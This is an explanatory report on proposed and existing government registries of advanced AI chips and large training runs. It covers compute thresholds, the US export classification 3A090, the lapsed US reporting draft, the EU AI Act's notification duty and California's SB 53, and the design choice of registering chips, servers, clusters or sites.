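# National registries of AI chips and large training runs: what triggers a report, and which hardware goes untracked

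## What the two kinds of registry record, and why governments want them

A national registry of AI hardware is a government record of who holds advanced AI chips, where the chips are and what condition they are in. A registry of training runs is a record of who is using very large amounts of computing to build an AI model. Both exist mainly as proposals.

### Chips, operations and runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly, using large amounts of data, until the model does its tasks well. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each elementary calculation is called an operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation). Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as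 two operations under an industry convention that the US Commerce Department adopted in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024).

A training run's size is its total number of operations, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. The two are easy to confuse. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so one chip would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days if they never paused, but in practice they take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

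Accelerators working on one task have to wait for data from each other, so the speed of the network between them matters. A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one task. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) separates data-centre accelerators from gaming processors such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 largely because the gaming processors exchange data with each other too slowly. Chip models also differ in speed, so analysts often measure hardware in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

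A training run counts as large when it uses more operations than a threshold, which varies between rules. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), while the US draft set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

### What goes into a record

A complete chip record gives the chip's identity, holder, place and status, and the date the entry takes effect. The holder is the person or company responsible for the chip under the registry's rules, which may be the owner or whoever has possession of it. Status can be in transit, stored, installed, in repair, retired or destroyed. If a cloud company installs a new H100 in a data centre in Ohio on 3 March, the record gives the chip's serial number, the company, the address, "installed" and 3 March. If the company then sells the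 chip to a competitor that leaves it running in the same rack, the holder changes but the place doesn't, which is a transfer. If the company instead moves the chip to its own site in Texas, that is a relocation. If the chip fails and goes back to the manufacturer, its place and status change, and its holder may also change, depending on how the rules define a holder.

A run record has to work differently, because a run is an event that lasts weeks or months and leaves a set of weights behind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report their current and planned training activities and the physical and digital security around them. Developers also had to report who owned and who possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous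 abilities. The record would also need the developer's name, the cluster, the start and end dates and the total operations to be of much use. Because developers report planned activities too, some entries will describe runs that never happen.

Each record can be used to check the other. Multiplying the number of chips a company holds by their speed and the time available gives the most operations it could have performed. This arithmetic is enough to make it believable that a company with a hundred H100s did no large runs, but it can't support the same declaration from a company with a hundred thousand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the same point about clusters, whose specifications show whether they could train a model of a given size.

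A list of chips does not show what the chips are being used for. Shavit observes that training a model for a harmful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a good purpose. Most AI development also happens on chips that developers rent from cloud companies and use remotely, according to Sastry and colleagues. The holder in the chip registry and the developer in the run registry will therefore often be different companies, and a government can connect them only if the cloud company knows who its customers are.

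### Licences, export controls and lists of models

Registering something means telling the government about it, while a licence is permission that the applicant needs before acting and that the government can refuse. A government could require both for the same activity. Shavit treats them as separate rules that one monitoring system might support, with reports for large runs in general and prior approval for runs that look especially dangerous.

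An export control is a licence requirement that applies when goods go abroad. The United States has used them on advanced AI chips since 2022, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department put forward an interim final rule that extends them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five additional countries. TechCrunch estimated that the threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. Such a rule governs the sale but does much less to control what happens to the chips in the years that follow. Ansari argues that export controls depend on an ability to check who is using a chip after the sale and to notice when it moves on through a third country, but don't provide either.

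Licences can come with reporting duties, so licensing and reporting are not always separate. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule rescinds, capped the number of chips that most countries could import. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says those caps could rise for providers that met security standards and accepted strict reporting. This would have produced records only of the companies that wanted more chips.

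A registry of finished models differs from a registry of chips or training runs. China's internet regulator, for example, keeps an algorithm registry to oversee recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see next. By the time a model is a product, its weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy without leaving a trace. This is the main reason to start tracking earlier, with the training run and the hardware.

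### Why chips can be counted

The argument for registering chips is that they are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skilled people have civil liberties that rightly limit how closely a state may follow them. A chip is a physical object that very few companies know how to make. According to Sastry and colleagues, in the early 2020s Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. They also report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract production at the most advanced sizes in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world, as of 2023, that could make chips with fine enough features.

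These chips are also expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most buyers are data-centre operators, which have the staff and systems to report what they own. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they remain a small fraction.

Sastry and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone could secretly build a chip plant near the state of the art. A known plant might under-report its output, so they suggest putting instruments on the production line and checking the plant's purchases of materials. The next stage is harder to monitor, because many more sites cut up wafers and package chips than manufacture them. Shavit therefore wants a chain of custody in which the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing.

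All of this makes the count of chips leaving the factory reliable, but it is weaker evidence of where a chip is two years later. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators by 2023, and Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to locate many of them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A single estimate of a hidden trade is uncertain, but even if the true number were a fraction of that, a government that knew how many chips left the factory would still know rather little about who holds them now.

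### From a directory of owners to a registry

Shavit's 2023 paper proposed a "chip owner directory" as one part of a larger system for checking compliance with rules on training. Each chip would save occasional snapshots of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether any had taken part in a forbidden run. Sampling keeps the number of inspections small. If one chip in twenty had taken part, sixty random inspections would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so a cheat could avoid detection by training on a secret stockpile.

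Shavit therefore proposes a directory that ties each chip's unique number to its final owner when the chip leaves the chain of custody. Somebody must then keep it current as owners resell or damage chips. The same random inspections would check the directory's accuracy. If one owner reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the authorities would investigate whether the loss was real. Shavit suggests that an international consortium maintain the directory, because governments that distrust each other would all have to rely on it.

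Sastry and colleagues took up the idea a year later, proposing an international AI chip registry that would record transfers. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to detect diversion and determine who was liable for it. In principle the two designs are equivalent, since a complete ledger of transfers yields a list of current owners, but a single unreported sale would leave the wrong holder on record until someone inspected the chip.

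The 2024 paper also discusses the drawbacks more openly. It asks which privacy interests a registry would affect, how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse one, and whether small users could be exempted, and it says these questions should be answered before a registry is built. Its authors say they disagree about which of their proposals would be desirable. In favour of a registry, they note that governments already track border crossings and large cash payments, and that a registry limited to industrial quantities of specialised chips would cover few private individuals.

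In April 2026, Ansari sorted twenty hardware-based mechanisms by readiness and rated chip registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering effort but no fundamental research. Sastry and colleagues, however, consider attaching a unique identifier to a chip cheaply, without harming it, an open problem. They are probably judging different levels of security. A registry could start with ordinary serial numbers and cooperative companies. Making an identifier that a determined smuggler cannot remove or forge is harder, and Ansari too reports that the leading candidate, which fingerprints the tiny physical irregularities in each chip, needs further research.

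### The American draft and what became of it

Governments want these records so that regulators can find out about breaches and penalise them, and so that export officials can track where chips end up. Sastry and colleagues add a diplomatic reason. During the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union created pressure for an American build-up, and countries that cannot see each other's computing power might make similar mistakes.

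The United States gave a narrower reason, national defence. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The cluster reports had to cover each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information on whether industry can support national defence. The department therefore said it wanted to know how many US companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use, and what adversaries might do with them. In its public announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security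 put more weight on keeping pace with a fast-moving technology.

The bureau began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The draft rule of September 2024 would have replaced this one-time survey with quarterly reporting. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The rule would have created a registry of clusters and runs that recorded a qualifying cluster's location and power but not its individual chips, so the registry could not have tracked a chip moved from such a cluster to a warehouse.

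The new administration revoked the order in January 2025, and the draft never became law. The draft would have added a section 702.7, but on 20 July 2026 the relevant part of eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated code of commerce regulations, still ended at section 702.6. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal. The department's power to run surveys does not depend on the revoked order, and the code still requires companies to answer them, so the department could presumably ask the same questions again. But a survey starts going out of date the day it closes, and nobody has to correct it when a cluster grows or changes hands.

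Congress has since considered a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which covers location checks on exported chips. No country is known to run a full registry of AI chips, in which every chip has an entry that must be kept current. Ansari found that existing rules on large training runs rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

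## Which hardware has to be registered: chip, server, cluster or site

A registry has to define what counts as one entry, and that choice determines much of what a government can find out later. For a company with 100,000 H100s in two buildings on one campus, the registry could require an entry for each chip, each server (an AI server usually holds eight accelerators), the whole cluster, or each building.

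| Unit | Entries in this example | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | The model, place and holder of every accelerator | The most entries, and an update for every change | How the chips are connected |
| Server | About 12,500 | The machines that operators buy and install | An eighth as many entries | Accelerators swapped in or out during repairs |
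| Cluster | 1 | The largest single job the hardware could do | Few entries, but a technical judgement about networks | Stored chips, and clusters under the threshold |
| Site | 2 | The address, operator and power supply | Little per site, but most sites may be irrelevant | What is inside the building |

### The speed line for chips

A chip registry needs a rule for which chips count, since phones and cars contain processors too. American export law already defines advanced chips by their speed, under classification 3A090 in its list of goods that may need an export licence. The classification doesn't require anyone to register chips, but a registry could use the same definition. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, when they consider how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

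The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text as it stood that February. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Accelerators commonly double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so the score is about the same at either precision. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

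Paragraph a of 3A090 covers every chip that scores 4,800 or more, though some that are not meant for data centres are eligible for a licence exception. It also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if their "performance density", the score divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers a band of weaker chips. A data-centre chip that scores 2,000 with 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7 and falls under paragraph a. With 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4.0 and it would fall under paragraph b, where fewer destinations needed a licence. With 700 square millimetres, its density would be 2.9 and neither paragraph would cover it. The density test makes sense because buyers can make up for slower chips by installing more of them, but it also lets designers avoid the controls by using more silicon.

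Current chips far exceed these thresholds. Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, scores 15,832 according to the hardware company Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, more than three times the main threshold.

The lower lines depend on marketing as well as engineering. A chip that scores less than 4,800 drops out altogether if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This keeps most gaming hardware out, at the price of letting a seller's description settle some cases. (The Chip Security Act has exclusions of its own.)

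Sorting chips this way takes little work because the score uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its documents. A regulator could publish a list of the models covered, and nobody would need to measure anything. The Bureau requires more evidence when the stakes are higher. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter who wants an individual review of sales to China must have an independent American laboratory confirm the specifications of each shipment, though the laboratory may test just a sample.

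### An identity that lasts

If H100s have to be registered, inspectors need a way to tell each one from thousands of identical chips. A chip's entry is useful only if someone who opens the rack two years later can match the chip to its record.

Serial numbers are enough for honest owners, but anyone can copy a label onto another chip or scrape it off. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger form of identification, in which each chip contains a private key, a secret number that never leaves it. The manufacturer would give the registry a matching public key. To check a chip, the registry would send it a fresh random number, the chip would sign that number with its private key, and the registry would test the signature against the public key. A counterfeit with only a copied serial number couldn't produce a valid signature.

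H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state that had physical possession of the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device pass as that chip. They estimate that a robust identity would take one to three years and might require new chips, which would need more than another year to make up most of the world's computing power. They think a registry of chips, owners and locations could start within a year, given political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in these estimates.

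The identity also has to survive maintenance. It should belong to the processor itself, because technicians replace the circuit boards and servers around it, and a number taken from the board would then describe a different chip. Nobody should reissue the number of a destroyed chip. A chip without power can't sign anything, so an inspector in a warehouse would need a mark to read. A durable identity therefore probably needs both a physical mark and a cryptographic key, linked by a registry entry. This helps only with enrolled chips, and stock made before the registry opens would need to be enrolled separately.

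### Why not register the server?

Operators mostly buy, install and insure servers, so a server registry would fit the inventories they already keep. The export rules are a partial precedent because they classify complete computers separately, though the classification depends on whether the computer contains a chip that meets the 3A090 test.

Registering servers doesn't track chips removed during repairs. If an operator replaces two failed accelerators in a server, the server keeps its serial number and its entry remains correct, even though two of the original chips are now elsewhere. Across 12,500 servers, a few hundred accelerators could leave this way without making any entry false.

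If servers were sealed, counting them would also count the chips inside, but each repair would need a visit from someone with authority to break the seal. Scher and Thiergart discuss tamper-proof enclosures that an operator could fit around existing chips or whole servers, and estimate that these would take one to three years to develop. A simpler compromise is to register each server and list the identities of the accelerators inside it. This is effectively a chip registry grouped by server, and it brings back most of the updating that server registration was meant to avoid.

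### The cluster in the American draft

A list of chips or servers doesn't show whether the hardware can work together. The US draft rule *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), which never took effect, addresses this by defining a reportable cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link from A to C. The cluster must also have a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. This figure excludes speed gained through "sparsity", in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data.

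At the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the threshold is about 100,000 H100s. But the draft does not specify a precision, and mentions integer and floating-point operations only as examples. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough. A company with 70,000 H100s could argue that it trains only at 16 bits and has nothing to report, while the government could answer that the definition depends on the cluster's theoretical maximum speed. Measuring the cluster in TPP would have avoided this dispute, because that score already adjusts for precision.

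The threshold is also very high. A cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a reportable run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days at peak speed. A cluster a fifth as large could do it in two months without appearing in the registry. The developer would still have to report the run, but the government would have no hardware entry to check the report against.

The export rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The draft's threshold equals 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits, more than 130 times as much. The two rules have different purposes, and the export rule counts only the computing power provided to those companies, but it shows that regulators have been willing to impose duties at much smaller amounts.

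### Sites and the one-megawatt line

Registering buildings avoids having to specify how chips are networked. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as one possibility, that every data centre drawing more than one megawatt, enough to run about 1,000 H100s with their cooling and other equipment, should register with a central regulator. They would include data centres that have no AI chips but could take them later. This is the best argument for registering buildings, because the regulator learns where a large cluster could go before anyone installs it.

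Registering sites would produce a long list of mostly irrelevant buildings. Thousands to tens of thousands of data centres worldwide are estimated to exceed one megawatt, and only about 500 to exceed ten. According to a 2024 estimate, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, though that share has presumably fallen since. Buildings that house a bank's payment servers or a photo archive would need entries. Some buildings would be sensitive for reasons unrelated to AI, such as those that run a government's classified networks.

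A site entry is easy to check from outside, because a large building with a heavy power supply is hard to hide from the electricity company. But the power supply doesn't show whether the site runs accelerators or ordinary servers. Malaysia seems to be moving towards tracking both power and chips. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

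Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because only a few companies make them, chips are closer to what the rules are about, and a determined state could hide a small site. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. But this argument is about governments that cheat on treaties. They accept that tracking data centres may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where the parties are companies with employees who might report them. A national registry is closer to domestic regulation, so its designers have less reason to rule out tracking sites than the treaty literature suggests.

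### Registering the chips inside large aggregations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed combining these units. Its comment on the American draft, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), recommends a registry of every large aggregation of advanced chips in the United States, including the individual graphics processors in each one. The size of the cluster would determine who has to register.

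The institute mainly argues that, because developers often rent their hardware, a government that asks only developers about their plans will overlook the companies that own the hardware. A hardware registry would show where the hardware is before a run begins. To keep the registry accurate, the institute wants chip makers to report large purchases and the identity of the buyer, cloud companies to report the models and numbers of chips in their data centres, developers to name the hardware used for each reportable run, and owners of large clusters to report significant resales. It also wants the government to plan for gradually more direct verification, including security features on the chips.

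The overlap between these reports is the most convincing part. If a manufacturer reports selling 20,000 chips to a company that declares 15,000, the regulator knows whom to ask about the other 5,000. Under the draft alone, the regulator would have only the company's figure for the cluster's total power.

The weak point is the registration threshold. The institute takes its definition from Executive Order 14110, which set the same threshold of 10^20 operations per second but required the machines to be in a single data centre, with a network above 100 gigabits per second. An owner of 40,000 H100s would not have to register any of them, at either precision. In a footnote, the institute suggests that 10^19 may be a better threshold, since a cluster of that speed could finish a run of 10^26 operations in roughly a quarter of a year. At 16-bit precision, this would lower the threshold to about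 10,000 H100s.

A list of individual chips and their locations would also be valuable to spies and thieves. The Commerce Department called even the less detailed information in its draft extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it. In its comment, the institute does not weigh this risk against the benefits of recording every chip.

### Two halls and a faster link

Suppose a company has two halls with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a link of 100 gigabits per second. At 16 bits each hall reaches 6 × 10^19 operations per second, so neither is reportable under the American draft. The company then upgrades the link to 400 gigabits per second. There is now one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20, over the threshold, although nobody has bought, sold or moved a chip. (At 8 bits both halls were reportable from the beginning.)

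The draft doesn't make clear whether the upgrade triggers a report. It applies to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Upgrading a cluster's network probably counts as developing the cluster, but the draft doesn't define "developing" or specify how to measure the link's speed. Twenty cables of 100 gigabits per second carry 2,000 together, but an operator could count each cable separately and claim that no connection exceeds 300. If the halls are in different cities, the operator could also argue that the line between them isn't data-centre networking. The executive order was clearer on this last point, because its single-site condition would have kept distant halls separate however fast the link.

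That condition was already becoming obsolete when the draft dropped it. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect methods that exchange data less often to make this easier. Their example is 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, which together equal one cluster of 100,000. If splitting the work added 30% to the cost, a government that wanted to hide a run could easily afford it. A company normally has no such motive, but it would if a rule made a single large cluster burdensome.

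The November 2026 export rule instead adds up computing power across "linked data centers", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sites with only a digital connection count as linked if the operator pools their hardware, spreads work across them or keeps copies of the same data at each so that they operate as one. Because the test depends on how the operator uses the sites, a slow connection doesn't exempt them. The test is also vaguer, and companies that copy data between sites for ordinary reliability may be unsure whether it covers them. Under the rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when the use of their computing power changes, even if the chips have not moved, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

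A numerical threshold is easier for a registry to apply than a description of use, but an operator whose sites would cross the threshold if joined should also have to declare the links between them and report any upgrade. Otherwise the regulator could have an accurate entry for each site and no way to learn that the sites now operate as one machine.

### Small owners and older chips

Suppose 500 companies own 200 H100s each, for a total of 100,000. Each company's chips draw only about a quarter of a megawatt, so a site registry with a one-megawatt threshold would miss all of them. The cluster definition would miss them too unless fast links join the machines, and even then no single company possesses the whole cluster. A chip registry would cover them unless it exempts small holders.

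Using so many scattered machines for one large run would be hard, and keeping 500 owners quiet about it would be harder. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a big pool of consumer hardware. A commercial pool, in which a broker rents out spare capacity from many owners, is more realistic. Requiring the broker to report the total would cost much less than registering every small owner, but it would work only for pools that have a broker.

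Older chips raise a similar difficulty. A data-centre chip that performs 290 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an 800-square-millimetre processor would have a TPP of 4,640 and a density of 5.8, just short of both tests in paragraph a of 3A090. Paragraph b would cover it, but a registry that borrowed only paragraph a would miss it. 100,000 such chips would be as fast as about 29,000 H100s. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both paragraphs whatever its density, and ten chips just under that threshold match the TPP of one H200.

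Cluster and site definitions handle this better because they add up all the hardware regardless of chip model. Electricity costs also discourage the use of old chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so a chip four years behind uses between six and seven times as much power for the same work. Most buyers therefore prefer new chips, except those who want to avoid the registry, who are the most important to detect.

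### Should the thresholds change over time?

The American export thresholds have changed often. The first version of 3A090 dates from October 2022. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced its main paragraph with the present two. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) describes how the rewrite dropped the speed of a chip's connection to other chips as a criterion. Designers could easily avoid the controls under that criterion by slowing the connection without slowing the processor. In January 2026 the Bureau added a higher threshold for exports to China. A chip may get case-by-case review if it scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X qualifies with a score of 20,800 by Introl's figures, about 1% below the limit.

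The case for revising thresholds is that hardware below a fixed limit can do more over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If this held from 2024 to 2026, about 11,000 H100s could do in 2026 what took 100,000 in 2024. A fixed power threshold has a similar problem. Each new generation of chips fits more computing into the same megawatt, so a site just under the limit can hold more computing power every year without having to register.

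Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models are the concern. If the concern is any model above a certain level of ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. Dividing it by three each year would take it from 100,000 H100s to about 1,200 in four years, close to the one-megawatt site threshold, which would produce thousands of entries. If the concern is only the most capable models of the day, the threshold can rise, since the leading developers will generally use the most hardware. The Commerce Department evidently expected to raise its draft thresholds, because it promised to update them as technology advanced and said that doing so might limit how many more companies came under the rule.

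Predictability is the main argument against frequent revision. A data centre takes years to plan, and its owner wants to know in advance whether it will have to report. Changing definitions also makes counts harder to compare. If the number of registered clusters falls from 40 to 25 after the threshold rises, the count alone doesn't show whether anyone shut down a machine. Announcing changes ahead of time eases both problems. The 2025 text of 3A090 did this for chip factories, which had to presume that a chip was controlled unless they could show otherwise. One way was to show that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

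A published schedule also lets designers keep their chips below the threshold. The 2023 rules addressed this with what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone", where chips that miss the threshold but defeat its purpose may require prior notification to the government. A registry could similarly ask makers to declare any data-centre chip within, say, a fifth of the threshold, without requiring every owner to register it.

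On balance, the case for raising thresholds over time is stronger for clusters than for chips. A government that stops requiring reports on smaller clusters can ask for them again later, provided the clusters still exist and their owners are known. But if it raises a chip threshold, it stops recording who holds the chips that fall below it, and would have to find them again if it lowered the threshold years later. By then, better algorithms will have made those chips more useful than they were when they left the registry. A chip registry would therefore do well to start with a fairly low threshold, apply any increase only to new chips, and keep existing entries open until the chips are destroyed.

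## When a training run becomes reportable

Suppose a company decides on 20 January to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the run will take about 87 days. Training starts on 1 April, passes 10^25 operations (the European threshold) on 3 April and 10^26 (the American one) on 29 April, and ends on 26 June. The company releases the model in September. A rule could require a report when the company plans the run, starts it, crosses a threshold, finishes training or releases the model. In this example, the release comes more than seven months after the plan.

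### What a government can still do at each point

In January the company has spent almost nothing on the run. The government can ask how the company will protect the weights and test the model, check that it has access to enough chips, and find its own testers. If the law allows the government to refuse the run or set conditions, doing so at this stage costs the least. But the company may still change the size of the run or drop it, and outsiders can't easily tell when a proposal has become a plan.

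The start of training leaves evidence, such as the cluster's logs and a jump in its power use. At that point, the government can still stop the run before the weights are worth stealing. But developers start runs all the time, and most are small experiments. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this by treating a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of its "large pre-training run", the main run on a large amount of data that builds its general abilities.

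Crossing a threshold is the easiest event to define precisely, but the warning it gives depends on the size of the run. The run in the example passes 10^26 a third of the way through, while a run of 1.1 × 10^26 passes it with nine-tenths of the work done. At that point a government could still ask for a pause or test a saved copy of the model, but someone could already steal the weights.

Once training ends, the developer knows the total compute used, and testers have a finished model to examine. A government can still delay the release. But the end date is often unclear because developers usually keep training a model after its main run.

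Once a company releases a model, a regulator can fine the company or, if the company hosts the model, restrict access to it. If the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A rule that applies only at release also doesn't cover any model that the company keeps for itself.

### The American draft, the European Union and California

| | US draft rule (2024) | EU AI Act, Article 52 | California's SB 53 |
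|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never took effect | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations in a training run | More than 10^25 operations in total | More than 10^26 operations in total |
| Trigger | Conducting a run, or planning one within six months | Meeting the threshold, or knowing that the model will meet it | Deploying a new model |
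| Deadline | Quarterly | Without delay, and within two weeks | By the time of deployment |
| Who receives the report | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public |

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as in force on 27 July 2026, the two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers allocate hardware well in advance, under the Commission's guidelines they should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the company in the example makes its estimate on 20 January, its notice is due by 3 February, eight weeks before training. If it waits until 31 March, the notice could arrive on 14 April, when the run has already done more than four times 10^25 operations. A company that reserved 100,000 chips months earlier would struggle to argue that it learned the total on the last day,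 but the guidelines don't set an earlier date for the estimate.

The notice must give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model does not present "systemic risk", the law's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The developer has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards it has added or plans to add don't count as a reason for an exemption. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

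Under the American draft, the same company would have missed the 15 January filing date by five days and reported the plan on 15 April, two weeks into the run. The Bureau of Industry and Security would then have sent questions about security and testing, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Its answers could have arrived after the run passed 10^26. If the company had decided on 10 January, the government would have known eleven weeks before the start. The Federal Register text defines "training" but not "plans", so the company would have had some freedom to choose between the two filing dates.

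SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires transparency and incident reporting, prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). As enacted, it covers a developer once it begins training a model it intends to take past 10^26. The public report on a new model is due only at deployment, which is September in the example. SB 53 is therefore of little use as a registry of training runs, though it produces a public record of the resulting models.

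The rules also cover different developers. The American draft applied to anyone located in the United States, and to US citizens, permanent residents and companies (including their foreign branches). The European rule applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training happens. A model for internal use can still count if it is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether this covers a model that a developer uses only to write its own software.

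Some rules and proposals set much lower thresholds. Executive Order 14110 set one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the Commerce Department planned to cover in a separate survey. The European Commission also treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" if it can generate language, images or video. The model's developer must then keep technical documents and supply them on request, but doesn't have to notify anyone. Rahman describes a treaty, proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025, that would monitor training from 10^22 operations and ban it above 10^24.

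### The European record so far

The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission expected developers already training such models to notify it within two weeks of that date. Developers of models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the record of older models may remain incomplete until that date.

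For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers for failing to notify it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the Commission discovers a model it should have been notified about, it can also classify the model on its own initiative.

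The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and the Commission has not named their recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and required them to provide those summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The requests concern models that already exist, so they don't show whether developers are giving notice of new runs.

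Article 52 of the EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Comparing the list with independent estimates of which models exceed 10^25 FLOP would be the simplest way for outside researchers to check whether companies comply.

### Two ways to count

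The Commission accepts any counting method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

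The other method starts from the model's design. For a large language model of the standard kind, the total is approximately:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes about two operations per weight to process each token, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^25 operations. A regulator could ask for both calculations and compare them.

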